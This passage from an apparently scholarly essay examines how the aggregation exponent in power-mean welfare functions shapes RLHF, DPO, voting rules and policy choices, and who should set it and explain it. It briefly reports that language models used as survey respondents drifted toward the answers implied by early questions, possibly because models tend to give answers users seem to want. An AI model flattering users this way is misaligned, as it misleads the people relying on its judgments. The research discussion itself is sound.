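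A more basic difficulty for all these methods is that preference data don't show how well off people are. Comparisons show how much more someone likes one response than another, but adding 100 to all of that person's rewards would leave the predicted choices unchanged. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. Rankings by maximin or the geometric mean can change because they depend on how well off each person is.

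To fill in the missing information, Xiong and Singh assume that every objective has the same expected reward, C, under some baseline model. Applied to groups, this assumption would treat every group as equally well off under the baseline, so a group that the baseline served badly would get no priority for that reason. C also matters because it sets the zero point of the power mean.

### Implicit weights in standard training

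A system without an aggregation parameter still assigns weights to people. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that training a classifier for accuracy maximises a particular welfare function. This function treats everyone as benefiting equally from a correct prediction and gives everyone's benefit the same weight. In their example, a school uses a model to decide which students should get help with an exit exam. Maximising accuracy ignores who gets the help and how much each student would gain from passing.

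Standard RLHF is harder to interpret. It fits a single reward function, r, to everyone's choices and assumes that the probability of preferring response 2 to response 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₂ − r₁)))

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that r can rank responses in the opposite order from the average of people's individual rewards. Suppose 70 percent of people gain 1 point from response X compared with response Y, while the other 30 percent lose 10. The average effect is a loss of 2.3 points. But the first group chooses X 73 percent of the time and the second almost never does, so X wins 51 percent of comparisons and gets the higher r. Increasing the second group's loss to 1,000 points would hardly change this, because they already reject X nearly every time.

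Aouad and colleagues also derive the implicit weights for the case where differences between responses follow a normal distribution. Each person's weight is the average of P(1 − P) over the comparisons, where P is that person's probability of choosing one response. P(1 − P) is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and 0.0475 for someone who picks her favourite 95 percent of the time, so people with strong preferences count for less. These weights do not depend on who is worse off, so they do not correspond to any value of the parameter p.

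Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative that trains the language model without a separate reward model, has a related problem. Building on earlier work on RLHF, Shirali and colleagues show that DPO in effect ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers a response to a random alternative. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developers included.

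In one example, two equally common groups give three responses rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4), so the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. If the third response makes up 2 percent of the alternatives and the other two are equally common, DPO ranks the second response highest. At 4 percent, it ranks the first response highest, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct this.

Similar effects appeared in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. The answer that won under the Borda count was only the second or third choice of each of three political groups. A modest change in the mix of alternatives changed the winner.

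Shirali and colleagues also criticise DPO for favouring mediocre responses. One group gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, another gives them 4, 1 and 0, and a third gives them 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries have the highest average, but DPO ranks medium ones first, which is a fault if the goal is to maximise the average. But if we treat these rewards as utilities, every power mean with p below about 0.79 also ranks medium summaries first, because either alternative gives two of the three groups zero. DPO favours medium summaries because they win more comparisons, though by small margins, so it cannot be relied on to protect the worst-off in other cases.

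Aouad and colleagues propose recovering the average by replacing the usual training loss with one that counts only whether the model predicts each choice correctly. If people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, the response that most people choose also has the higher average reward. In simulations with artificial users modelled on real people, their method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. But it would not correct their own example of X and Y, because tastes there are far from symmetric and X would still win with its 51 percent majority.

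### How preprocessing changes the trade-off

Engineers often adjust utilities or rewards before combining them. They may cap very high values, raise very low ones, or rescale each person's numbers to a common range. Applied to the three original options, these adjustments can change the winner even if the aggregation parameter stays the same:

| Adjustment | A | B | C | Best average | Best minimum |
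|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 10, 12) | (5, 7, 9) | (6, 6, 6) | A | C |
| Cap at 8 | (2, 8, 8) | (5, 7, 8) | (6, 6, 6) | B | C |
| Floor at 6 | (6, 10, 12) | (6, 7, 9) | (6, 6, 6) | A | All tie |
| Each person from 0 to 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0.75, 0.25, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | A | B |

The cap gives the average some of the effect of a lower p, because gains above 8 no longer count. The floor hides how badly off Person 1 is in options A and B. Rescaling sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, so Persons 2 and 3 score 0 in option C, even though everyone has 6 there before rescaling. Maximin then selects B, so a designer who chose maximin to protect Person 1 would no longer get the option that is best for Person 1.

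In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) used a similar floor. They compared ways of choosing whom to help with data from five randomised trials, and scored some results by the geometric mean. To avoid "complications" with this score, they scaled up the estimated utilities to a minimum of 1.

The effect of that minimum depends on the outcome. If the outcome is income in dollars, someone at the minimum gets 10,000 times the welfare weight of someone on $10,000. On a ten-point scale of well-being, the weight can be at most 10 times as large. The five trials measured outcomes as different as income, headaches and test scores, so the same rule can give the worst-off very different priority in each. Replacing every value below 1 with 1 also means that improvements below 1 count for nothing, while adding a constant to everyone's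 utility moves the zero point.

One of the methods that Xiong and Singh tested for comparison clipped negative rewards to zero so that the power mean would work, and it generally performed poorly. With p = 0.5, a reward of 0.01 gets ten times the weight of a reward of 1, but a reward of −0.01 gets no weight. Small improvements to the lowest rewards therefore have no effect on training. Xiong and Singh suspect that this explains the poor results.

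### Choosing a voting rule

A voting rule has no exponent, but the best rule can depend on one. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, study rules that give options points according to their place in each voter's ranking. The rule does not use the voters' utilities directly, but the designer wants the winner to have a high power mean. In a large electorate where voters' utilities are independent and no option has a built-in advantage, the best number of points for place k is

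E[(U_k^p − 1)/p], or E[ln U_k] when p = 0

where U_k is a voter's utility from her kth choice and E is the expected value.

Suppose there are three options and utilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If first place earns 1 point and last place earns 0, second place should earn 0.5 at p = 1 and 0.67 at p = 0. Suppose also that 55 voters rank X first, Y second and Z third, while 45 rank them in the reverse order. X gets 55 points at either value of p. Y gets 50 at p = 1 and loses, but 67 at p = 0 and wins. An organisation that adopts the evenly spaced points of the traditional Borda rule has in effect chosen p = 1 for voters whose utilities are distributed this way.

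As p falls towards minus infinity, the best rule approaches a veto system, which counts only how many voters rank each option last. As p rises towards infinity, it approaches plurality, which counts only first choices. In simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, each standard rule did significantly worse than the best rule for at least some values of p.

The exponent p did not always matter. In one simulation, voters preferred options close to them in an imaginary space, and for every p tested, the Borda rule did almost as well as the best point system found. Armstrong and Mattei prove that if a lottery picks the winner with chances proportional to points, counting only first choices is best at every p, provided that voters' utilities are independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

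### Reasons for the chosen values

The reasons that researchers gave for their settings fall into five groups:

| Reason | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default, or no stated reason | p = 0.5 in Xiong and Singh; the implicit weights of standard RLHF |
| Numerical convenience | The minimum utility of 1 in Sharma and Wilder; clipping rewards at zero |
| Results on held-out data | q between 0.001 and 5; positive tilts between 0.1 and 200 |
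| Ethical argument | p = 1 in Aouad and colleagues, who cite Harsanyi; p = −∞ to avoid a serious weakness on any objective |
| Limits of the data | p = 1 in Shirali and colleagues, because comparisons do not reveal levels of well-being |

Engineers can reasonably reply that many of these choices do little harm, because they test their settings, can change them later, and often find that they barely affect the outcome. In the vehicle data, q = 5 greatly improved accuracy on the worst-served devices without lowering average accuracy, so the team did not have to decide how much average accuracy to give up.

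Sharma and Wilder compared helping the people with the worst predicted outcomes with helping those likely to benefit most. In one analysis, they simulated accurate predictions of benefit by giving the model part of the outcome in advance. When the data had little bias, targeting by benefit was better unless the planner gave someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 25 times the weight of someone at the 25th. Planners with very different views about inequality could therefore agree on the policy. With heavily biased data, the required ratio of weights was much lower in some trials, and it fell to 1 in the trial of aid to very poor households in India.

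Reversibility is a good defence when the setting is easy to change and someone monitors the results. Xiong and Singh's method makes p easy to change. Li and colleagues suggest training models at several values of q and letting each device use the one that works best for its own data, which is a simple policy portfolio. When each device can have its own model, nobody has to accept worse service for another's benefit. But a system that allocates jobs or medical treatment cannot offer everyone their preferred model, and correcting the parameter later does not compensate a patient whom the system has already turned down.

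Testing is a good defence of a parameter setting only when the tests measure results for the people who might lose. In the biological dataset, raising the tilt to 50 reduced overall accuracy by 1.3 points but produced a gain of 7.7 points for the rare class. A test of overall accuracy would have shown only the loss. Reporting both figures would show the trade-off, but more testing could not determine whether the gain was worth the loss.

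## Who should set the parameter, and how it can be elicited

Tests cannot determine which trade-off is worth making, so someone has to decide. The main candidates are the system's designer, a body of experts, an elected authority and the people affected. Any of the four could use existing methods that infer an exponent from a person's past decisions or answers to questions.

### Can experts supply only the facts?

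In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins wrote that economics deals with "ascertainable facts" and ethics with "valuations and obligations". On a strict reading, an expert should describe options A, B and C and leave the choice to someone else. The motive is good, since knowing how to calculate a power mean gives nobody special authority over how much Person 1's losses matter, and a technical report can make its author's opinions look like findings.

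With three options and three people, the expert can hand over the table of utilities. But software that trains a model needs a score to compare an enormous number of possible models. If the engineer declines to choose an exponent, the software will usually take the average, which is p = 1.

In *The Restoration of Welfare Economics* (2011), Tony Atkinson, who devised the inequality index, makes a similar complaint about his own profession. Economists, he writes, are assumed to work out what is possible and leave the criteria for choosing to "others". He asks who these others are, and doubts that policymakers would recognise the welfare functions economists use, let alone accept that the functions cover all their concerns. Of some 65 articles in the regular issues of the 2009 *American Economic Review*, 20 contained welfare analyses but none examined welfare criteria. Atkinson had already written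 about this neglect in *The strange disappearance of welfare economics* (2001).

Atkinson wanted economists to state several ethical positions and work out what each implies. In *Economics as a Moral Science* (2009), he distinguishes two kinds of disagreement, using the example of a 2 percent French tax on fish that funded compensation to fishermen when diesel prices rose. One critic might say that the fishermen would end up bearing the tax themselves, which is a claim about how markets work. Another might see no reason to give fishermen priority, which is an objection to the ethical criterion.

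His figures for American household income show how much the criterion can matter. Between 1990 and 2006 the mean rose by a fifth, but the geometric mean ended barely higher than it started. An economist who reported only one of them could have described either healthy growth or near stagnation, depending on which they chose. Reporting both shows readers that the difference comes from moving p from 1 to 0.

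Baujard's *Values in Welfare Economics* (2021) distinguishes four positions on the role of ethical values in expert advice. The first excludes them. The second allows only minimal values on which everyone agrees, but this would not settle the choice between A, B and C, because every move from one to another harms somebody. The third allows any values that the expert makes explicit, and the fourth denies that facts and values can be separated.

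Baujard's own position builds on the work of the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin, who separates evaluative statements from value judgements proper in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*. An analyst can say that B is best at p = 0 without endorsing p = 0. This works only if the analyst states the exponent, because "B is best" on its own sounds like a finding. In *Value judgments and economics expertise*, Baujard (2013) goes through the stages of producing expert advice to identify which values enter at each stage and who holds them.

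Later technical steps can change the exponent's effect, so declaring it at the start is not enough. Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, questions the common assumption that applying an ethical theory adds no further value judgments. She warns that a policy can improve the measure of well-being used in practice while reducing well-being as the theory defines it. A similar problem arises if a committee chooses p = 0, which favors option B, and a programmer then adds 10 to every utility to avoid zeros. The documented exponent is still 0, but option A now ranks first.

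Godard, in *L’expertise économique du changement climatique planétaire*, argues that the division between experts who supply facts and politicians who set values is too neat to be honest. That seems right for the aggregation parameter. Experts have to use some value for it, but they can disclose which one they used.

### What each candidate can offer

Designers know how their system responds to the exponent and can test it easily. But they may work for a company with a stake in the result. A company that earns the same amount from every satisfied user has a commercial reason to favour the average. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) excludes the company that controls an AI system from the stakeholders whose preferences count. In its model, the system works like a voting rule, with stakeholders as the voters and possible outputs as the candidates. Even then, somebody has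 to decide who counts as a stakeholder, and the system's task limits its outputs in ways that stakeholders may not know about.

People usually defend expert bodies on the grounds that they make decisions better informed. Holst and Molander, who study the accountability of experts, include two other aims of public deliberation, mutual respect among citizens and an inclusive process. A panel of economists is well placed to notice that an analyst has counted the diminishing marginal value of money twice, but it has no comparable advantage in deciding how much a gain to the worst-off should count. If the panel meets in private, it also does little for mutual respect or inclusion.

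An elected authority can claim a right to impose a decision on people who disagree, and voters can remove it from office. But it cannot debate every value judgement in every analysis. The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments* presents Finkel's list of 65 value-laden decisions in cost–benefit analysis, along with the ways analysts rationalise or hide them. A legislature could more realistically set an exponent, or a permitted range, for a whole class of decisions, much as the UK Treasury does for distributional weights.

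It would also have to approve the measure of utility and the zero point, since the exponent means little without them. Winsberg (2025), in *Managing Values in Science*, doubts more generally that people can put their values into a form they can hand to scientists. He suggests that modellers in policy-relevant areas may have to involve stakeholders directly in decisions about method.

The people affected often know things that designers miss. In Boston, officials and developers used an algorithm to schedule school starting times and tried to reduce racial disparities. They overlooked other values and constraints that mattered to the people involved, so the community objected and the city did not adopt the schedule. But the people affected also have their own interests, and any method of combining their views can favour some of them.

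Who should set the parameter depends partly on whether people can refuse the system. A music service can reasonably choose its own exponent and publish it, because a dissatisfied listener can leave. A welfare office's claimants don't have that option, so the case for an elected authority is much stronger there.

### A vote on the exponent

Suppose Persons 1, 2 and 3 vote on the exponent, and each knows which option will follow:

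| Exponent | Winning option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.33 | A | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Between −4.74 and 0.33 | B | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Below −4.74 | C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If all three vote in their own interest, Persons 2 and 3 choose an exponent above 0.33, which selects A, and Person 1 loses. A direct vote on the options would have selected A too, so voting on the exponent gives Person 1 no extra protection. It also lets the majority present the result as a neutral application of a formula.

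A little generosity would not change this. Moving from A to B takes three points from Person 2 and gives three to Person 1. Even if Person 2 ignored Person 3's loss, she would have to value Person 1's points at least as much as her own to prefer B.

Majority voting does not always favour the better off. If the options are (3, 3, 12) and (4, 4, 5), the two worse-off people would vote for an exponent below about −0.53, which selects the second option. They would each gain one point, and the third person would lose seven. The vote depends on how many people gain, not on how much they gain or how well off they were to begin with.

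Averaging the proposed exponents instead of taking a majority vote creates another problem, because the result depends on how the parameter is written. Suppose nobody may propose more than 1, and Persons 2 and 3 both propose 1. Person 1 can then propose −17, which brings the average down to −5 and selects C. If the three instead average the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), the two proposals of p = 1 make the average infinite, and A wins. The median avoids this problem because it selects the same person's proposal under either convention, but here that gives A again.

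Armstrong and Mattei found that the best voting rule can depend on the exponent p, so a group that wants the best rule for choosing p has to know p already. Suppose that two thirds of a large electorate share Person 2's ranking and one third share Person 1's. With evenly spaced points, A wins with an average score of 0.67, against 0.50 for B. Under the utility assumptions from the earlier example with X, Y and Z, the best rule for p = −0.5 gives second place 0.8 points, and B wins with 0.80, so whoever selects the voting rule can decide the result.

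### Veils, supermajorities and outside bodies

A veil of ignorance would remove the conflict of interest, but it would not necessarily help Person 1. Suppose the three people vote without knowing which position they will be in. They are then deciding how much risk to accept rather than how much to help someone else. If their utilities already reflect their caution about risk, as Harsanyi's do, all three choose A, which has the highest average. They would choose B only if they were also cautious about risks to utility itself.

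A group can create a partial veil by setting the exponent before it knows what decisions will come up. If three similar decisions follow and the positions rotate, choosing A every time gives each person 2 + 10 + 12 = 24 points, compared with 21 from B and 18 from C, so everyone does better with the average. But if Person 1 is worst off every time, she gets 6 points from A, 15 from B and 18 from C. People who are poor or seriously ill can often predict that they will be near the bottom again, so even when the vote is held in advance, they and everyone else have a good idea of where they will stand.

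A supermajority rule would let a minority block changes. In a group of three, Persons 2 and 3 make up two thirds, so only a unanimity rule protects Person 1. In a larger group, a 75 percent threshold lets the worst-off block a proposal only if they make up more than a quarter of the voters. Persons 2 and 3 can block changes too, so whoever sets the default has more power than any voter. If the exponent starts at 0, Person 1 can prevent a move to A, but Persons 2 and 3 can prevent a move to C. If it starts at 1, Persons 2 and 3 can keep A for ever.

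An outside body, such as a court or an ethics committee, has nothing to gain from A and could choose B or C. Its members would still need a reason for their choice, and the three people would need some way to challenge it. As a compromise, the outside body could set a limit on p and let the group vote within it. If the limit is p ≤ 0, Persons 2 and 3 can no longer get A, and B is the best result left for them. Person 1 then gets 5 instead of 2.

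This works only if the outside body also controls the utility scale. Otherwise the majority could add 10 to every utility, choose p = 0 and get A without breaking the rule.

### Learning the exponent from past decisions

Pardeshi and colleagues look for the exponent that best explains past decisions, instead of asking people which exponent they want. One of their examples is the thousands of decisions US public health officials made during the Covid-19 pandemic, such as whether to close schools. If the officials were roughly maximising a welfare function, their choices contain information about it.

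The method assumes that the function is a power mean with a separate weight for each person, so the decision-maker can count some people's utility more than others'. The researcher knows everyone's utilities and observes either a welfare score for each option or, more realistically, which option in each pair the decision-maker preferred. The algorithm searches for the p, and if necessary the weights, that best fit these data.

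A decision-maker with equal weights who prefers B to both A and C must have p between −4.74 and 0.33. Asking her to rank A and C narrows this range to values above −0.11 if she prefers A, or below −0.11 if she prefers C. To narrow it further, the researcher needs different options.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, with known weights, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of people, so going from 18 people to 18 million requires about five times as many. With unknown weights, it grows in proportion to n log n, so the same change requires millions of times as many. If the decision-maker gives the wrong answer at random 10 percent of the time, the researcher needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons, and at 40 percent, 25 times as many.

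The guarantees behind these results are very cautious because they cover the worst case. For 18 people with known weights, the formula requires about 4.2 million comparisons to ensure, with 95 percent confidence, that the learned rule's error rate is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. Ordinary data should need far fewer. The guarantees also limit the rate of wrong predictions, not the error in the estimate of p. For example, exponents of 0.3 and −4 give the same predicted winner among A, B and C, even though Person 1 gets far more weight at −4.

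If the weights are unknown, the data may not show whether the decision-maker cares about the worst-off. Someone who maximises a weighted average, with between a half and two thirds of the weight on Person 1 and the rest split equally, also ranks B first. She favours Person 1 and would still do so if Person 1 were the richest of the three. Only decisions in which somebody else is worst off can distinguish concern for the worst-off from favouring Person 1.

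### The test on food donations

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with data from a US nonprofit that delivers donated food to hundreds of recipient organisations. The utilities came from 18 real stakeholders, but the researchers made up the exponent and drew the weights at random. They calculated welfare scores from these, added random errors and checked whether the algorithm could recover the original exponent and weights. The test therefore shows how well the algorithm works when its assumptions are true. It provides no evidence about which exponent the nonprofit followed, or whether it followed one.

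When the algorithm received welfare scores, the invented exponent p was 2.72, which gives extra weight to people who are already better off. The estimates came closer to it as the sample grew and the errors shrank. When the algorithm received only comparisons, the invented exponent was −1.62, and the estimates varied more. The researchers suspect that a change in p affects the fit less when p is negative. A further test with p = 1.62 supported this by producing much more consistent estimates. The method is therefore least precise for negative values of p, which many people concerned about fairness would want to use.

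The search covered exponents from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1. With equal weights, every exponent in that range ranks B above C, so the algorithm could not represent a decision-maker who prefers C. If it also fitted the weights, it could reproduce her preference by giving Person 1 more than two thirds of the weight, but this would misrepresent her concern for the worst-off as favouritism.

The 18 utility functions came from an earlier project in which stakeholders designed the nonprofit's allocation algorithm. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, whose volunteers drive donated food to recipient organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they thought donations should be allocated. The models used eight features, including travel time, local poverty, access to food and the time since a recipient's last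 donation. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings into a recommendation for staff.

Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the resulting algorithm and considered it fair. In tests on historical data, the algorithm distributed donations more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency. The process also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. This is useful for the nonprofit, but it is a problem for learning an exponent from past decisions, because inconsistent decisions may not fit any single value.

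Lee and colleagues argue that optimisation alone cannot find a "right" balance between equity and efficiency. Their framework lets stakeholders judge that balance directly, but the researchers themselves chose the Borda rule to combine those judgements.

The "utilities" in these data also measure how desirable a stakeholder considers an allocation, not how well off the stakeholder would be. A very low exponent would therefore give priority to the stakeholder who found the allocation least desirable. That might be a donor who dislikes long drives for volunteers, while the people who most need food may not be among the 18 stakeholders.

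### Asking comparison questions

*AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) chooses each question based on the previous answer, which requires far fewer comparisons. It combines losses, so p = 1 gives the average loss and p = ∞ gives the largest. It assumes each group's weight is known.

A simple version of the search with two equally weighted groups works as follows:

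1. The questioner asks whether it is better for one group to lose 1 unit and the other nothing, or for both to lose 0.75. The first option has a score of 0.5^(1/p), so someone who prefers the equal loss has p above 2.41.
2. If she prefers the equal loss, the questioner raises it to 0.875, which tests whether p is above 5.19. If she prefers the unequal loss, the questioner lowers the equal one to 0.625, which tests whether p is above 1.47.
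3. The questioner continues to halve the remaining range until it is small enough.

The search halves the range of possible scores, not the range of exponents. Becquey and colleagues measure the distance between two exponents by the largest difference between the scores they can produce. With these two groups, going from p = 10 to infinity changes the score no more than going from 1 to about 1.2. Asking many questions to distinguish 10 from 1,000 would therefore be wasteful.

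The method is quick because ten halvings reduce a range about a thousandfold. In experiments, it needed at most 10 questions on average, and never more than 25, to find a power mean within 0.0001 of the target.

Becquey and colleagues ran 100 experiments with four language models as respondents, starting the search at p = 1 or at infinity. The models were GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, which newer models have since replaced. In a scenario about disaster relief, all four ended up close to the average when the search started at 1, but tended to end up nearer to the worst case when it started at infinity. Llama 4 was more egalitarian than Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3.

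If a respondent had one fixed exponent, the search would end at the same value from either starting point. These models' answers led it to different values, so they had no stable exponent for the method to find, and an accuracy of 0.0001 meant very little. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models stuck to the position implied by the first questions, perhaps because language models tend to give the answers users seem to want. They propose mixing in random dilemmas to weaken this effect.

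People may be just as easy to influence. Lee and colleagues found that the way they asked participants to build their models may have affected the beliefs participants expressed. In the Finnish survey on redistribution, the form of the question also greatly changed the estimate of ε. Anyone who elicits an exponent should at least start from both ends and report both results. If they differ, deciding which answers to believe requires another value judgement. *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025) similarly argues that theorists who infer individual welfare from inconsistent choices have to state the values they rely on.

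Even with a reliable exponent, one would still need to measure people's utilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that one comparison per person is not enough to determine which of two responses an egalitarian rule should prefer. Two comparisons per person can be enough under mild conditions, because they show which preferences occur together in the same people. How long someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

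People who know how a system will use their answers have a reason to distort them. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), which learns a separate reward function for each stakeholder, has to assume that the preferences they report are genuine. For example, at p = 0, B beats A by 6.80 to 6.21. But Person 2 can get A by falsely claiming that B would give her only 5 points instead of 7, which lowers B's score to 6.08. She then benefits from a rule meant to protect Person 1.

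### What an elicited exponent proves

At best, these methods recover an exponent consistent with a person's choices. They do not show that the person reasoned with a power mean, since many other rules could produce the same choices. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes a decision rule, which covers every case, from a local comparison, which concerns two possible results in one case. Inferring a general rule from answers to local comparisons always requires an assumption about the rule's form.

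The methods also cannot show that the choice was right. Pardeshi and colleagues hope that a learned function could help others imitate a "successful" decision-maker. But judging success requires a standard, which may already include a view about how much the worst-off should count. An algorithm trained on the records of an agency that neglected poor districts would learn to reproduce that neglect, and would do so more closely the better it fit the records.

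Officials who had the right to close schools in 2020 have no obvious right to decide how a hospital's software ranks patients in 2026. If the hospital uses an exponent learned from those officials' decisions, the hospital has made the choice and should answer for it. The same applies if it uses an exponent elicited from a language model, which nobody elected and patients cannot hold to account.

A safer use of these methods is to check what institutions already do. Rosenfeld and Xu describe this as an inverse problem, in which a researcher starts with a policy and infers which welfare function it maximises. An auditor can do this without the authority to set the exponent. If an agency says it uses p = 0 but chooses A over B, that one decision shows something is wrong, because A beats B only when p is above 0.33. Either the agency used a different exponent or it measured the utilities differently,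 and Person 1 has good grounds to ask which.

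## Explaining the parameter to the people it affects

Person 1 can challenge a decision only if she knows how the exponent affected it, and she learns almost nothing from a notice that the agency used p = 0. The agency can explain who gets what under that exponent, how much a small gain counts for different people, and how far the exponent would have to move to change the result. People need more than one of these explanations because each leaves something out.

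### From an exponent to a sentence

People can't judge a point of utility without knowing what it represents. Suppose a council is choosing between three home care plans. The figures in A, B and C are hours of help a week, and the council counts each hour as one point. Person 1 lives far from the others and carers spend more time travelling to her, so the total falls from 24 hours in plan A to 21 in B and 18 in C.

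| p | Plan chosen | Hours for Persons 1, 2 and 3 | Weight of Person 1 relative to Person 3 in plan A | Equally distributed equivalent of chosen plan | Distance to nearest switching value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2, 10, 12 | 1 | 8.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | A | 2, 10, 12 | 2.4 | 7.18 | 0.17 |
| 0 | B | 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 6.80 | 0.33 |
| −1 | B | 5, 7, 9 | 36 | 6.61 | 1.33 |
| −4 | B | 5, 7, 9 | 7,776 | 6.10 | 0.74 |
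| −6 | C | 6, 6, 6 | 279,936 | 6.00 | 1.26 |

These weights apply only to plan A, because they depend on how many hours people have. At p = −1, for example, a small gain for Person 1 counts 36 times as much as the same gain for Person 3 in plan A, but only 3.2 times as much in plan B.

A resident shouldn't need to read this table. The council could instead send her one sentence:

| p | Sentence for residents |
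|---|---|
| 1 | "We chose plan A because it provides the most hours in total, although one person gets only 2 hours while the others get 10 and 12." |
| 0.5 | "We chose plan A because plan B would take 3 hours from each of two people to give 3 to the person with the fewest, and we did not think that was worth it." |
| 0 | "We chose plan B because plan A would give two people 3 more hours each but leave the third with 2 hours instead of 5." |
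| −1 | "We chose plan B because plan C would take 4 hours from two people to give 1 to the person with the fewest." |
| −4 | "We chose plan B, but only narrowly, because plan C would take 4 hours from two people to give 1 to the person with the fewest." |
| −6 | "We chose plan C, where everyone gets 6 hours, because plan B would leave one person with 5, even though it would provide 3 more hours in total." |

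Most of these sentences compare the chosen plan with a rejected one. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, designed a similar template for a robot that has to balance speed against other goals. The explanation describes what an alternative route would improve, what it would make worse, and why the improvement isn't worth it. For example, a route might be 5 minutes shorter but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. In an experiment, the explanations made participants better at judging whether the robot's plan was the best available given their own preferences, and more confident in their answers.

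That test would also work well for explanations of an exponent, because it measures whether people can tell when they disagree. But the robot's goals did not belong to different people, so the experiment doesn't show how someone would react to reading that her own loss was worth it.

The switching values can also be put in plain terms. Plan B wins when p is between −4.74 and 0.33, that is, when a small gain for one person counts between 1.6 and 53 times as much as the same gain for someone who already gets twice as many hours. A resident may find it easier to say whether her own view falls in that range than whether her p is below 0.33.

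### What the translations leave out

The weights hold only for small changes because they change with every hour moved. At p = −1, giving Person 1 three more hours in plan A would justify taking at most 9.4 hours from Person 3, who has 12. Applying Person 1's weight of 36 to all three hours would instead justify taking 108 hours, far more than Person 3 has.

An equivalent does not show who loses when one plan replaces another. At p = 0, plan B is as good as giving everyone 6.80 hours, but so is a plan that gives the three people 3, 10 and 10.5 hours. If that plan replaced B, Person 1 would lose two of her five hours, and the published equivalent would stay the same.

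Lists of outcomes depend on the options offered. A resident might support p = 0 because it gives everybody at least 5 hours. If the council then withdraws plan B, the same exponent selects plan A, by 6.21 to 6.00, and leaves Person 1 with 2 hours. The council could avoid this misunderstanding by showing what its exponent would select in several decisions.

The distance from the exponent to a switching value is also a poor guide to how close a decision was. B beats the runner-up by 0.59 hours at p = 0 and by only 0.10 hours at p = −4, even though 0 is nearer to a switching value. The council should therefore publish the lead as well.

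### Why one value is not enough

People who reject the council's exponent need to know what other exponents would imply. *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (Creedy, 2019) shows how an analyst who reports results for only one or two values can mislead readers about a tax reform.

His example has eight people with incomes of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000. Suppose a reform lowers the poorest person's income from 5 to 4 and raises the next person's from 10 to 15. Atkinson's index falls if ε is below about 1.6 and rises if ε is higher. An analyst would therefore call the reform progressive using only ε = 1 and regressive using only ε = 2.

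The reform stops raising the equally distributed equivalent at almost the same point, an ε of 1.59. This means the reform is an improvement unless an extra dollar counts more than three times as much for one person as for someone with twice the income. People on both sides of the argument can use that statement.

Another of Creedy's changes shows why people also need to know what the report measures. Raising the third income from 20 to 25 harms nobody, but it increases the index when ε is above about 3.9. At such a high ε, the equivalent depends almost entirely on the poorest person's income, which has not changed, while the mean has gone up. The equivalent still rises at every finite ε. A headline saying that the reform "increases inequality" would be correct for someone with an ε of 5, even though welfare rises under that person's own welfare function.

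Rankings don't always change with ε. If incomes follow a lognormal distribution, a common approximation in which the logarithm of income has a bell curve, the index is

1 − exp(−εv/2)

where v is the variance of log income. A reform that lowers v then reduces inequality at every positive ε. But Creedy points out that benefit rules and tax thresholds bunch people at particular incomes. New Zealand's public pension, for example, produces a large spike near the bottom of the distribution. Reporting a range therefore matters most for reforms that affect people on benefits.

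UK officials already have to do something similar. HM Treasury tells them to calculate switching values for at least the preferred option and to present the results to decision makers. But its advice on welfare weights suggests testing uncertainty about a group's income, not about the exponent of 1.3. For the earlier example of a programme that passed at 1.3 and failed at 1.25, the switching exponent is 1.26, which would show a minister that the decision depended on the exponent.

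### Policy portfolios

The council can show residents all three plans, but software that distributes aid or schedules health workers may have thousands of possible policies. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, propose reducing them to a portfolio, a small set that contains a nearly optimal policy for every p up to 1. A policy is nearly optimal for a given p if it achieves at least a chosen share, s, of the best possible score at that p.

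The method relies on the fact that a policy's power mean never falls as p rises, so the best available score never falls either. It works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses s and calculates a starting exponent, −ln n / ln(1/s), where n is the number of people or groups. For three people and s = 0.9, this is −10.4. At this exponent or any lower one, a policy's minimum is at least 90 percent of its power mean. The best policy at −10.4 is therefore good enough for every lower exponent, including maximin.
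2. The algorithm finds the best policy at the current exponent and adds it to the portfolio. Among the care plans, this is C.
3. It then looks for higher exponents that the same policy can cover. It sets a lower bound, a, at the current exponent and an upper bound, b, at 1. If the policy's score at a is at least s times the best score at b, the policy is good enough for the whole range between them.
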